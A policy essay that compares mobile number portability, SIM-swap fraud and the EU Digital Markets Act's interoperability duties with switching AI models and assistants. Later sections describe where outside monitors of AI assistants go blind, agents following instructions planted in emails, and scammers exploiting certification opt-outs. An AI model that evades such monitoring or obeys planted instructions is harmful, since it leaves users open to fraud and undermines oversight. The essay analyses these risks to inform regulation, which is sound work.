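In many countries, a mobile number's first digits used to identify its network. In New Zealand, for example, 021 meant Vodafone and 025 meant Telecom. Carriers used those digits to decide where to send a call, which no longer works once customers can take their numbers elsewhere. A typical transfer, or "port", now goes like this:

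1. The customer gives the new carrier her number and some details of her old account.
2. The new carrier sends these to the old one, which checks them and approves the transfer.
3. The carriers record in a shared database that the number now belongs to the new network.
4. When somebody calls her, the caller's carrier looks up the number in the database and sends the call straight to the new network.

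Carriers can manage without the database by sending each call to the customer's old network, which forwards it. Buehler and Haucap (2004), in *Mobile Number Portability*, note that forwarding typically costs less to set up but more per call, because calls take a longer route. With forwarding, every call to a customer who has switched still passes through her old carrier.

For AI models, a gateway's settings do the database's job.

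### Did prices fall?

Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013), in *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare*, studied 47 mobile providers in 15 EU countries from 1999 to 2006. Most of these countries introduced portability because the European Commission required it, so conditions in each market are less likely to have determined the timing. Prices and demand affect each other, so the researchers used changes in providers' costs to separate the two. They estimate that portability cut prices by at least 4.15% and benefited consumers by at least €2.15 per person per quarter. That was about 15% of consumers' total gain over the period, so most of the gain had other causes.

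American customers benefited unequally. According to *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability*, average prices fell by $0.50 a month for plans with the fewest minutes, $3.30 for intermediate plans and $8.00 for the largest. The paper attributes this difference to carriers having overcharged the groups that found it hardest to leave. Heavy users probably had more contacts who knew their number, and so more to lose by changing it.

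The speed of the transfer also seems to matter. Lyons, in *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices*, compared 30 countries between 1999 and early 2006, using average revenue per minute as the price. Regulators' targets for completing a transfer ranged from two hours in Ireland and Australia to 30 days in France. Prices fell by about 8% to 9%, with a lag of roughly a year, where the target was five days or less, but Lyons found no significant effect where it was longer.

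Prices in the faster countries fell further in the long run, by 12% to 15%, because mobile prices adjust slowly. In Lyons's preferred estimate, portability cut prices by 7.66% at first, and 38.3% of any price change carried over into the next quarter. The total effect is therefore 7.66 ÷ (1 − 0.383), or about 12.4%. Consultants advising Ireland's regulator had assumed a fall of 3%.

Britain's experience suggests why the speed of number transfers matters. A transfer there originally took 25 days on average, and in the first two years only 12% of households that switched carrier kept their number. After the average fell to five days, the share rose to about 18% for households and 80% for businesses.

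Lyons's result has some weaknesses. Lyons had data only on target times, not actual ones, and chose the five-day threshold partly to get enough countries on each side of it. Lyons also couldn't account for transfer fees or for other telecoms rules that may have changed at the same time. But the result fits reasonably well with Cho and colleagues' estimate. If fast portability cuts prices by 8% or 9%, slow portability does nothing, and the two are equally common, then the average cut is a little over 4%.

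Easier switching doesn't always lower prices, though. Lyons cites a study of South Korea that found portability cut switching costs by more than 35%. Customers of the largest carriers switched more, but fees kept falling at about 7% a year, the same rate as before.

Portability can also help the largest carrier. Shi, Chiang and Rhee (2006), in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs*, found that it lowered prices in Hong Kong but may have made the market more concentrated. Carriers there charged less for calls within their own network than for calls to other networks. As an invented example, suppose one network has 60% of all customers, another has 20%, and a minute costs 1 cent within a network and 5 cents between networks. Somebody who makes 100 minutes of calls, spread evenly over all customers, pays $2.60 on the larger network and $4.20 on the smaller one. The trouble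 of changing numbers keeps some people on the smaller network, and portability makes it easier for them to move to the larger, cheaper one.

Something similar could happen with AI models. A monitor probably works best on the model that most of the monitoring firm's customers use, so a bank that cares about monitoring might choose provider A because other banks already have. Easier switching would then improve the bank's monitoring but also make A more dominant, which most supporters of interchangeability do not want.

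### What callers could no longer tell

In many countries the caller pays for a call to a mobile, and the price depends on the network being called. That network bills the caller's phone company a termination charge for completing the call, and the company passes it on to the caller. Before number portability, callers could often recognise an expensive network by the number's prefix. Buehler and Haucap worked out what happens when callers can no longer do this.

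Their model has two mobile networks and a separate group of landline customers who call them. If landline customers make a − b × p calls at price p, and completing a call costs the network c, the most profitable termination charge is

(a + b × c) ÷ (2 × b)

This is already a monopoly price, because there is only one way to reach a particular customer. But each network has a reason not to charge more, since callers would notice and make fewer calls to it.

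After portability, callers know only the average price of calling a mobile. If two equal networks share the market and one raises its charge by 2 cents, the average rises by only 1 cent. That network earns the full 2 cents on each call it still gets, while the loss of calls falls on both networks. When both respond to this incentive, the charge becomes

(2 × a + b × c) ÷ (3 × b)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that completing a call costs 3 cents, and that callers would make 15 million calls if calls were free and 1 million fewer for each cent of the price.

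| | Callers recognise the network | Callers know only the average price |
|---|---|---|
| Termination charge | 9 cents | 11 cents |
| Calls | 6 million | 4 million |
| Profit on calls, both networks together | €360,000 | €320,000 |

The higher price hurts the networks as well as the callers. If only one network raised its charge from 9 cents to 11, its profit would rise from €180,000 to €200,000. But when both raise it, each earns €160,000.

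Mobile customers can lose too. In the model, the networks use their profit on incoming calls to make subscriptions cheaper, so a smaller profit means a smaller discount. The new entrant also stops offering the extra discount that compensated customers for losing their numbers. These effects can outweigh the benefit of easier switching, especially if the networks were already competing hard and many people call from landlines.

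Buehler and Haucap admit that their assumptions are extreme, since portability doesn't remove every switching cost and callers don't lose all their information. Lyons's price measure includes termination revenue, so the fall in prices in countries with fast transfers already accounts for termination charges. This result doesn't rule out the problem, because some regulators already limited those charges, which in the model is enough to make portability benefit mobile customers. The US avoided the problem because its mobile numbers had no special prefixes that portability could make unreliable.

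Another remedy is to tell callers which network they are calling. Finland and Germany set up free numbers that people could ring to find out, and Portugal used a sound to warn callers when they were calling another network. Finland also tried a sound, but removed it because so many callers found it annoying.

### One name, several models

A general model name hides a change of model much as a ported number hides a change of network. Buehler and Haucap's argument also suggests that when several companies serve a model under one name, each could have a reason to lower quality. Suppose a gateway divides requests equally among ten companies that run the same open-weight model, and one of them saves money by running a compressed version that makes more mistakes. If the bank sees only the average quality and sends fewer requests, that company bears a tenth of the lost business but keeps all of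 the savings. The other nine have the same incentive. We can't tell from the telephone model how often this happens, but it suggests that a gateway's customers shouldn't rely on a company's reputation if they can't see which company answered.

The bank has more control than a phone caller, who can't choose the other person's network. It can often request a dated version of a model or exclude a particular host. It is also easier to tell the bank which model answered than to tell a caller which network picked up, because software can read a version label with every answer, while a caller has to listen for a tone. A regulator could also set a minimum standard for every company providing answers under the same name, as telecoms regulators did with termination charges.

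### How thieves take over a number

Many banks and email services text a code to a customer's phone when somebody logs in or resets a password. Anyone who controls the phone number can receive that code. In port-out fraud, the thief pretends to be the victim, opens an account with another carrier and has the number transferred to it (FCC, 2021). In a SIM swap, the number stays with the same carrier but moves to the thief's SIM, the card or chip that links a phone to an account.

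Port-out fraud depends on the ability to move numbers between carriers, but SIM swaps would exist without it because people lose and replace phones. The available loss figures are for SIM swaps, so they don't measure how much fraud portability caused.

EPIC's *In re* (2024), a filing by an American privacy group, cites FBI figures of more than $72 million in reported losses from SIM swaps in 2022, compared with $12 million for 2018 to 2020 combined. SIM swaps still account for a small part of all reported internet crime losses, which SecurityWeek puts at over $70 billion in six years. But individual victims can lose everything, as did a Florida woman in EPIC's filing whose life savings were more than $68,000.

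According to EPIC, the thief usually has help from a carrier's employee, who may be an accomplice or may have been tricked. It says AT&T didn't notice when one employee made more than two dozen unauthorised swaps in a month, or act when a hacker tried to move 40 accounts to a single phone. Simple monitoring should have caught both patterns. Victims have also struggled to recover their money, partly because carriers cite the warning in their terms of service that no security is perfect, an argument at least one court has accepted.

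The FCC's *Protecting Consumers from SIM-Swap and Port-Out Fraud*, adopted in November 2023, requires mobile carriers to verify a customer's identity securely before moving a number to another SIM or carrier, and to tell the customer immediately about any such request. Customers can lock their accounts against both kinds of transfer. Carriers also have to train their staff, investigate reports of fraud and keep records of SIM changes. The FCC lets carriers choose their own secure verification methods because it worried that a fixed method would soon become outdated, but carriers must review their methods at least once a year.

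The FCC was also reluctant to make legitimate transfers harder, since they make up the vast majority of requests. It rejected a 24-hour wait for SIM changes as too burdensome. EPIC wanted the wait, with an option for customers to approve a change immediately by replying to an email. The FCC's concern was reasonable for SIM changes, because someone with a broken phone may need to call an ambulance. But Lyons's results give little reason to think that a one-day wait for transfers between carriers would weaken competition, since the price effect appeared wherever the target transfer time was five days or less.

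The FCC then gave carriers more time to comply. Some of the rules were due to take effect on 8 July 2024, while others awaited the Office of Management and Budget's review of their paperwork requirements. Three days before the deadline, the FCC postponed all of them until that review was complete and it had announced a compliance date, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). American Legal Blogger reports that trade associations had requested the delay and that the FCC didn't expect approval before late November 2024, a year after it had adopted the rules.

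*T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks* (Keverenge, 2026) reports the company's claim that successful swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022. This is T-Mobile's own count, and the federal rules may have contributed little to the drop because they came so late. The cost of failing to stop swaps may have mattered more, as T-Mobile paid $33 million over one in which a customer lost $38 million in cryptocurrency. Nationally, SIM swaps still made up 7% of the 2025 reports to the FBI in a group of five cyber threats that also includes ransomware and data breaches, according to a chart reproduced by Security Point Break (2026).

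Easy switching creates a similar weakness in the bank's system. If changing one line in the gateway's settings switches the assistant's model, an attacker who can edit that line could send every customer's messages to a model they chose. The FCC's remedies would work quite well here. The gateway could verify who is making the change, keep the setting locked by default and notify both the bank and its monitoring firm. That notice could have prompted a retest before the bank's customer lost her €8,000.

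### What stays the same after a transfer

A phone number works the same after it moves, but an assistant gives different answers on a new model. This limits what AI regulators can learn from the finding about speed. Once the carriers have checked who is asking, further delay in moving a number is mostly waste. But a delay in changing models gives the monitoring firm time to revalidate, and a five-day deadline for the whole move would push the bank to skip that step. Regulators would do better to set short deadlines for the providers' tasks, such as handing over records and giving access to the new model, and let the bank decide how long to test.

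The portability studies measured prices, market shares and benefits to consumers, but not whether people who switched carriers were better protected from unwanted calls. A user of the call filter Nomorobo had a right to take her number to a new carrier, but the carrier did not have to offer simultaneous ring, which the filter needed.

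## What have Apple's and WhatsApp's duties under the EU's Digital Markets Act shown about safety?

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers, large platforms that the European Commission has designated, to share the kind of feature that Nomorobo needed from phone carriers. By 2026 there were seven gatekeepers, including Apple, Alphabet and WhatsApp's owner, Meta. The first have had to comply since 7 March 2024.

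Apple in particular warned that opening its phones would endanger their users. More than two years later, there is little public evidence of such harm, but also little of the data that would reveal it.

### Three duties and their exceptions

Article 6(4) requires a gatekeeper to let people install apps and app stores from outside its own store. Article 6(7) requires it to give other companies free and effective access to the operating-system features that its own products use. Article 7 requires a gatekeeper's messaging service to exchange messages with competitors that ask for a connection. Under all three, the gatekeeper may take protective measures if they are strictly necessary and proportionate, but the Act accepts different reasons for them:

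| Duty | What the gatekeeper's measures may protect |
|---|---|
| Outside apps and stores, Article 6(4) | The integrity of the hardware or operating system, and users' security |
| Operating-system features, Article 6(7) | The integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant or feature |
| Messaging, Article 7 | The integrity, security and privacy of the messaging service |

Integrity roughly means that outsiders cannot tamper with a system or stop it from working properly. Suppose a customer connects another company's smartwatch to her iPhone. If the watch could install hidden software on the phone, it would threaten the phone's integrity, and the integrity exception in Article 6(7) would clearly apply. If the watch's maker copied her messages to its servers and sold them, the exception probably would not apply, because she would lose her privacy but the phone would still work as Apple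 designed it.

### What Apple checks in apps it does not sell

Before the DMA, Apple's own store was the only source of native apps for iPhones and iPads, according to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), part of the first official review of the Act. Several outside stores have since opened, including the Epic Games Store and AltStore PAL.

Their apps still have to pass through Apple. The company built more than 600 new APIs to comply with the Act, according to Apple's *Complying with the Digital Markets Act*, but its main safeguard is Notarization, a baseline check on every iPhone app regardless of which store offers it:

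1. The developer sends the app to Apple.
2. Apple scans it for known malware. A reviewer also checks that it works, does what the developer claims and does not endanger the device or its user.
3. Apple signs the app if it passes, and iPhones accept it from an outside store only with this signature.
4. Before installation, the phone shows the customer who made the app and what it is for.
5. If Apple later finds malware in the app, it can stop the app from launching.

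Notarization leaves out most of the App Store's rules on content and business. In February 2025, AltStore PAL began offering a pornography app called Hot Tub. Apple bans such apps from its own store and objected publicly that they put children at risk, but it had notarized this one. Notarization can also miss later changes, because an app can load new material from its maker's servers after approval. An AI assistant could change much more this way, since its provider can replace the whole model on its servers without sending Apple a new version of the app.

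The Commission's assessment of outside stores covers fees, eligibility rules and installation steps, but gives no figures on malware or fraud. A fair comparison would need the number of harmful apps per million installations in both outside stores and Apple's own, because some harmful apps get past Apple's full review too. The Commission acknowledges that even installation counts are hard to find.

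Without those counts, an absence of scandals is weak evidence of safety. If each installation from an outside store had a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a theft, there would still be about a 37% chance of no thefts after 100,000 installations. If harm turns out to be rare, Apple's Notarization check may be part of the reason. Europe has tried outside stores with that check in place, so its experience provides little evidence about what would happen without it.

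The check also gives Apple power over its competitors. The Commission opened an investigation into Apple's terms for outside stores in June 2024 and reached a preliminary finding of non-compliance in April 2025. The investigation was still open a year later. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) reports that it covers notarization. The free-expression group Article 19 objects in its *Complaint against Apple Digital Markets Act* (2025) that Apple's conditions in effect keep outside apps and stores from working with its system, and that Apple exempts its own apps from those conditions.

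One of the few available numbers comes from Epic Games, a longtime legal opponent of Apple. Epic told the Commission that 65% of people who started installing its store used to give up, and that this fell to 25% after Apple changed the process in July 2025. Epic is a well-known company, so the old process probably stopped 40 of every 100 people unnecessarily. The same process might also have protected people from a fraudulent store, but Epic's figures don't measure that.

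### Why the Commission rejected trust as a test

In March 2025, the Commission adopted a specification decision setting out how Apple must meet a DMA duty for nine iPhone features used by connected devices such as watches and headphones. According to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision* (2025), only the Apple Watch could show an iPhone's notifications with images and options to reply. Apple now has to offer other manufacturers the same features free of charge and without extra steps for the user. It also has to share a phone's saved Wi-Fi networks, including passwords, under the same user permissions it applies to its own devices.

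Apple objected to giving other companies access to notifications and to the history of Wi-Fi networks a person has joined. Notifications may include the login codes banks send by text, and a list of networks may reveal that someone visited a particular clinic. While the Commission was still preparing the decision, Apple warned that other companies "may not have the same commitment to keeping the user in control", as MacRumors' *Apple Warns of Privacy Risks in EU's DMA Interoperability Requirements* (2024) reported. They might move the data to their own servers and build profiles of people.

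The Commission rejected this argument in passages that *Keeping the Gate* quotes. It found that lawmakers had considered cybersecurity and data protection as grounds for limiting access under Article 6(7) but chose integrity alone. It also held that a gatekeeper cannot restrict other companies merely because they are not the gatekeeper and so "cannot be trusted". Trust is the gatekeeper's subjective judgement, which nobody outside can verify. MLex, a regulatory news service, sums up the requirement as "objective" integrity. The Act's wording supports the Commission, since Article 7 names security and privacy while Article 6(7) doesn't.

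This rule is justified because, if distrust were enough, a gatekeeper could exclude every competitor, much as AT&T once excluded the Carterfone. However, requiring proof works better for some dangers than for others. Apple can test whether a watch attacks a phone, but it cannot see what the manufacturer does with notifications on its own servers, so the misuse that Apple predicted is among the hardest to prove in advance.

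European data protection law still applies to the manufacturer, and the user can still refuse permission. The European Commission maintained in *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025) that its measures fully respect privacy and security. The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that intervened in court against Apple, argues in its *Legal Corner* (2026) that Apple should compete on trustworthiness. That would work if customers could tell which manufacturers deserve their trust, but most people have no way to inspect a company's servers.

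It is too early to say whether the misuse has happened. Apple had opened four of the nine features by December 2025, including notifications, but automatic Wi-Fi connection was not due until 2026. The Commission published its review in April 2026.

The Commission's reasoning would help outside monitors by preventing a gatekeeper from rejecting a monitoring app merely because it doesn't know the developer. But Article 6(7) covers only features available to, or used by, the gatekeeper's own products. If no Apple service reads what another company's assistant writes, the article gives a monitoring firm no right to read it.

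Even a firm with a valid claim may have to wait, because a parallel decision in March 2025 lets Apple handle most other existing features through individual requests. Wavesblog's *Biting into better interoperability* (2025) quotes the Commission's own concerns that this system causes delays, may force developers to reveal confidential information to Apple, and lets Apple influence whether and when they get access. The Commission accepted the system because Apple had not designed those features for outside developers to use. It expects Apple to build new features so that others can use them from the start.

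Apple received 102 requests between 9 May and the end of 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22. Some of the others may have been too recent or too unreasonable to grant, but FSFE reports that developers still face uncertainty, delays and refusals. Access can also help developers build safety tools. One of Apple's new APIs lets outside apps send text messages in the background, for example in an emergency.

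### The features Apple held back

Apple has kept some features from EU users because of the DMA. It withheld Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, from EU iPhones in 2024 and released it there the following spring. In June 2026, it announced that the new Siri AI would not come to EU iPhones and iPads with that year's software. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple blames regulators for rejecting every proposal it made to support other assistants safely. Stan (2026) reported in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that Apple had given no timeline.

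Apple still planned to offer Siri AI to Europeans on Macs and on its headset, whose operating systems Article 6(7) does not cover. Its stated worry is therefore about what other companies' assistants would do with the same access, not about Siri AI itself. The delay leaves European customers worse off, but it is not evidence that interoperability harms anyone, because nobody has used that access yet. Apple may have been unable to make the access safe, or it may have hoped that disappointed customers would turn against the law, and its announcement fits both explanations.

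At a public compliance workshop, Apple's representatives made a more specific complaint. They said the company used to abandon features that failed its privacy and security standards in testing, but specification decisions now force it to release what it has built for others (Wolters Kluwer, *Apple’s Second DMA Compliance Workshop*). The March 2025 decision concerns features that Apple already gave its own devices, so Apple had presumably judged them safe there. But a version built for third parties can have new flaws, and a legal deadline makes a flawed version harder to withhold.

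Apple also told the EU's General Court in October 2025 that the DMA imposes "hugely onerous and intrusive burdens" and conflicts with legal protections for security, privacy and property, according to MacRumors' *Apple Hits Back at EU Law in Court* (2025). The court dismissed Apple's case on 8 July 2026 without deciding whether the interoperability duty in Article 6(7) endangers anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026) explains that the case concerned Apple's designation as a gatekeeper, and that Article 6(7) was not the legal basis for that designation.

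*EU's gatekeeper law survives 'illegality' attack; Apple will get another swing* (Crofts, 2026) notes that the argument failed because Apple made it at the wrong time. Apple had separately challenged both March 2025 decisions, and FSFE reported in July 2026 that this litigation was still open. The Commission interprets Article 6(7) as not allowing limits on grounds of security or privacy, but a court ruling in these cases could still change that.

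### Messages that leave WhatsApp

WhatsApp uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can read a message. When someone on another service writes to a WhatsApp user, the sender's app gets a public key for the recipient's device and uses it to encrypt the message on the sender's phone. The companies' servers pass the message along but cannot read it, because they never receive the private key that the recipient's phone uses to decrypt it.

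Two small services, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025. Connected apps must match WhatsApp's level of encryption, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Launching Third-Party Chat Support Across EU Countries* (2025). Meta must fulfil reasonable connection requests within three months, according to the European Commission's *Messaging interoperability*, so it cannot freely choose its partners. WhatsApp users decide whether to turn the link on and can keep outside messages in a separate inbox. The other service receives only the user's phone number, according to CyberInsider's *WhatsApp enables messaging interoperability with BirdyChat and Haiket*.

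Meta's *Messaging Interoperability* (2025) promises to maintain encryption and other privacy guarantees "as far as possible". The qualification is understandable, because encryption protects a message only in transit. Haiket offers voice transcription, and BirdyChat connects to office software. Features like these need readable messages or audio, and WhatsApp cannot inspect how the other app handles that content. Nothing suggests that either service misuses messages, but WhatsApp users have to rely on the services' word that they don't.

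Spam is a harder problem. WhatsApp cannot read messages in transit, even between its own users, so it has to look for other signs of abuse, such as an account that suddenly writes to hundreds of strangers, and rely on people to report what they receive. It knows much less about an account on another service, including how its owner registered and whom else they have contacted there. Meta warned in 2024 that if a connected service placed its own server between its app and WhatsApp's server, WhatsApp would also lose details of the sender's connection that help it detect spam and scams.

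Suppose the fraudster who phoned the bank's customer opens accounts on a careless messaging service instead. WhatsApp could limit how many messages each account sends, but it would need that service to identify the fraudster and block them from opening more accounts. Careless phone carriers caused a similar problem, but WhatsApp would at least know which service had delivered the message. The opt-in also limits the damage. If 2% of WhatsApp users had turned the link on, a fraudster who tried to message a million users at random would reach about 20,000.

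Article 7 keeps messages encrypted so that no company relaying them can read them. This protects people from eavesdropping, but it also prevents outside monitors from reading messages at a gateway. A fraud filter on either company's servers could not read the messages, so it would have to run on a user's phone.

The link has hardly tested these defences so far. The Commission gives no user numbers in its assessment and considers it too soon to judge the effects. Other services had expressed interest by April 2026 but had not connected. Meta's terms for outside services have covered group chats since September 2025, and voice and video calls are due in September 2027. With so little known traffic, a lack of spam reports would be unsurprising even if the defences were weak.

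### What the Commission's review measured

The Commission's review, published on 28 April 2026, has better evidence on what people choose than on whether they are safer. After gatekeepers had to show browser choice screens, Aloha reported 250% more new users of its browser, and Mozilla reported that Firefox's daily users on iPhones had doubled in Germany and France. These are the companies' own figures, and a small browser can grow quickly without taking much of the market.

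The results of Article 5(2) are more useful for judging the weak-model prediction. It requires gatekeepers to ask people before combining their data across services. For some gatekeepers, more than 45% of users refused, and in some situations as many as 90% did. Many people evidently choose more privacy when a screen asks them directly and refusing is easy. The prediction assumes that buyers overlook safety because they can't see it, so a clear choice at the right moment might change what they do. But comparing the error rates of two AI models is harder than refusing to share data, because it takes expertise rather than one tap.

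In the staff paper's assessment of Article 6(7), gatekeepers and respondents affiliated with them said that interoperability raises security and privacy concerns, while civil society groups and smaller businesses mostly wanted more interoperability. The assessment does not settle the disagreement or give a count of incidents that would show who is right.

Trusted Future, a critic of the Act, accused the Commission of ignoring harm to users' privacy, safety and security, and of providing no evidence that people want or use the new options. The browser figures show that the complaint about use is overstated, though it is fair for messaging and largely fair for outside app stores. The complaint about harm is partly justified, because the Commission can hardly rule out harm it has not counted, but critics also need counts to establish that harm has occurred.

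Apple wants lawmakers to repeal or completely overhaul Article 6(7), and to require the Commission to weigh users' safety, security and privacy in every decision. That requirement could bring back the unverifiable claims about trust that the Commission rejected, though weighing safety each time sounds reasonable. Supporters of open standards argue that openness improves security because outside experts can examine the standards, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. Experts could plausibly find flaws in an interface this way, but examining a standard would not reveal that a watch manufacturer was selling its customers' notifications.

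The next review is due in 2029. The Commission already asks app stores for installation counts, so it could also ask how many apps Apple has disabled for malware and where people had installed them from. Meta could report spam complaints per million messages for each connected service. A law on AI interchangeability could require such figures from its first day, along with figures for the period just before it takes effect, because without that baseline nobody could tell whether incidents had become more common.

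## How does the EU's Android decision check the safety of rival AI assistants?

The EU's specification decision for Google concerns AI assistants, which can read a person's screen and operate her apps, while its decision for Apple mostly concerned devices such as watches and headphones. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission told Google how to open 11 Android features to other companies' AI services. Many of these features had been almost exclusive to Gemini, Google's own assistant, according to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Around 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device.

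The decision also lets Google require assistants to pass a safety check before they get the most powerful features. Google thinks the check has dangerous gaps, while some supporters of openness think it gives Google a new way to keep competitors out.

### What the 11 features let an assistant do

Suppose a customer of the bank who has a rival assistant on her Android phone loses her card. When she says the assistant's wake word, a small sound model that listens for it starts the assistant. The assistant searches her recent emails to work out which card she means. It then opens the bank's app in a separate virtual window and taps through the menus as she would, while she uses the phone for something else. A model stored on the phone does some of this work.

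These steps match the Commission's four groups of features: invocation, context, actions and resources. Wolters Kluwer argues that a gap at any single step would stop a rival from competing with Gemini on merit.

| Group | Feature | What it allows | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button | Starting the assistant from any screen | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake words | Starting it by voice, even with the display off | No |
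| Context | Central access to apps' data | Searching data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Making suggestions unprompted, based on the screen, location and other signals | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receiving live input from the microphone, camera and screen | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carrying out tasks that other apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
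| Actions | Screen automation | Operating other apps by imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Changing settings, such as turning off Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Models already on the phone | Using Android's built-in models on equal terms with Google's services | No |
| Resources | The assistant's own models | Installing and running them on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Working while the user does something else | No |

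Wolters Kluwer counts twelve features, apparently because it still lists integration with Google's own services separately, as the April draft did. The Commission puts access to Gmail, Maps and several other Google apps under structured integration.

Google must offer all of this for free, including on other manufacturers' phones. It must not reserve the features for the phone's default assistant or make competitors' settings needlessly awkward. When Google's own services get a new function within one of the 11 features, competitors must get it too. Most of the work is due with the next major version, Android 18, and by 1 August 2027 at the latest. Google has until 1 August 2028 to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

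An assistant can use structured integration only for tasks that both the app and the user have made available. For screen automation, the Commission mentions the user's consent but not the app's. So even if the bank refused to offer card-blocking as a task for outside assistants, they could still operate its app through the screen. The monitor at the bank's gateway would have no access to the assistant's reasoning, and the activity would look like the customer using the app herself.

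### Two tiers of access

Any app can use the six open features if the user agrees. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, explains that the app's purpose doesn't matter and that the Commission rejected Google's request to restrict these features. The Commission reasoned that competitors need only the access Google's own services have, but Google can ask again. Data protection law and the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, still apply to these apps.

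For the other five features, Google may set conditions on privacy, security and integrity, but no further commercial ones. The process will work like this:

1. By 1 February 2027, Google publishes draft terms, on which other companies and the Commission can comment.
2. By 1 May 2027, Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications.
3. A developer applies to Google or to an independent certifier that Google has approved.
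4. The developer gets an answer within four weeks.
5. If the assistant passes, it can use the restricted features on the phones of people who consent.

Wolters Kluwer quotes several of the conditions. An assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret and act on a user's intent autonomously. It must also be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the dangers of software that acts for people. Its developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI and have procedures for checking how well the assistant withstands them. Bologa adds that the measures address data minimisation, or collecting no more data than a task requires.

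Google's own services must meet the same conditions. This is probably the best protection against unreasonable conditions, since Google would have to apply them to Gemini. It works less well if Google picks conditions that Gemini easily satisfies.

Google may temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices can cause immediate harm to users. Developers can appeal certification decisions to a body that Google appoints. Users can also opt out of certification for a particular service on their own phone, which gives an uncertified assistant the restricted features on that phone.

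A certificate shows only that an assistant met the conditions when it was tested, and its provider could replace the model a week later. If every new model needed a new certificate, a provider that released one every eight weeks and waited four weeks for each certificate would spend half the time running an outdated model. If new models never needed one, the certificate itself could soon be out of date. The Commission's summary gives no rule for when a new model needs a new certificate, and the AI Act leaves a similar question open for high-risk systems. A sensible compromise might be to rerun a fixed set of attacks on each new model and reserve the full assessment for larger changes.

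### Could an outside monitor use these features?

Several of the 11 features would be useful to a monitor, though none exists for monitoring. Any app can use the open features, so a monitoring firm could offer the bank's customers an app that reads the screen while they use an assistant, runs a guardrail classifier on the phone and keeps working in the background. The app would need a customer's consent but no certificate. It would benefit phone owners. For example, if an assistant told a customer that banks sometimes ask people to move their savings to a "safe account", the app could warn her before she moved her money.

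The app would see much less of what the assistant does. Screen automation happens in a separate virtual window, so a monitor that watches the main screen may miss it. Structured tasks pass between apps and might never appear on a screen. The app would see the assistant's reasoning only if the assistant displayed it. Nothing in the Commission's list lets one app stop another's action, so the monitor could warn the customer about a payment but not hold it.

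Access to the restricted features would help with some of this. A monitor with central access to apps' data could compare the messages an assistant sent with what the customer asked for, if the messaging app shared those messages. But a monitor would struggle to qualify as an assistant, because a classifier that only labels text does not act on anyone's intent.

The Commission says that services that don't use AI can request the features through a separate process, and the measures seem to call the successful ones "Qualified Services". A guardrail classifier is AI but not an assistant, so it isn't clear which process its maker should use. The Commission describes the four-week limit as applying to AI services, so a monitor that goes through the separate process might wait longer.

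A customer could also opt out of certification for the monitor on her own phone. That would probably work, but if people have to skip a safety check to use a safety product, they learn that skipping checks is acceptable, which is what fraudsters want them to believe.

If Google's own security software uses an Android feature to watch what assistants do, a monitoring firm could argue that Article 6(7) entitles it to the same feature. The July decision doesn't settle that argument, because it covers only 11 features. The Commission says Google must still meet its interoperability duties for features outside the decision.

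When Google publishes its draft terms, monitoring firms could, for example, ask it to require certified assistants to keep a log of their actions that users can pass to a monitor of their choice. Google would have to justify this requirement as a security measure, which seems possible, and Gemini would then have to keep such a log too.

### What Google and Apple object to

In August, two of Google's Android security executives set out Google's case in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They acknowledge progress since the April draft but argue that the final measures leave several loopholes, including one that lets apps access ambient data without a certificate. They warn that makers of malware want this kind of continuous, hidden access to microphones and screens.

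The Commission says competitors get this access under the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google, so if Gemini has to show people that it is listening, rival assistants do too. This addresses the concern about hidden listening but not the lack of vetting. Bologa points out that people may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation but still be unable to judge whether it will keep the recording secure.

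In its response to the April draft, Apple (2026) also objected that wake words could lead to accidental recording. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector falsely detects its wake word once every 100 hours. A phone that listens all month (720 hours) would start one assistant by mistake about seven times, or three assistants about 22 times in total. The risk is real, but Gemini already creates part of it, and a customer who worries about it can keep just one assistant listening.

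The opt-out is harder to defend. The fraudster who phoned the bank's customer could tell her that the bank needs her to install a "security assistant", then talk her through switching off certification for it. His app could then operate her banking app. Kleidermacher and Liderman call such loopholes "a gift to scammers". Google could reduce the risk of abuse, for example by blocking the opt-out during phone calls or delaying it by a day, but it would have to show that such measures were strictly necessary, because the decision also forbids needless friction for users. Bologa wants independent experts to test whether the safeguards withstand this kind of abuse.

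Even an honest assistant can be dangerous if it follows instructions that an attacker has planted in an email, as agents did in CAISI's tests. Screen automation increases the danger because the assistant might send money, whereas one that can only answer questions might give a bad answer.

Kleidermacher and Liderman also see a conflict with the Cyber Resilience Act, which requires secure design, and note that standards for AI agents are at an early stage. A European standard on AI security from December 2025 does not yet cover the risks specific to agents. Twelve people from security companies and related organisations signed their call for more consultation with experts. Several signatories know the subject because they work for laboratories that test or certify products, but those laboratories might also gain business from stricter certification.

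The article has weaker evidence on how much harm the decision would add. It cites an estimate of $442 billion lost to scams worldwide in one year, along with figures on fake voices and phishing emails. These show that phone fraud is a huge problem, but none compares phones that give outside assistants deep access with phones that don't.

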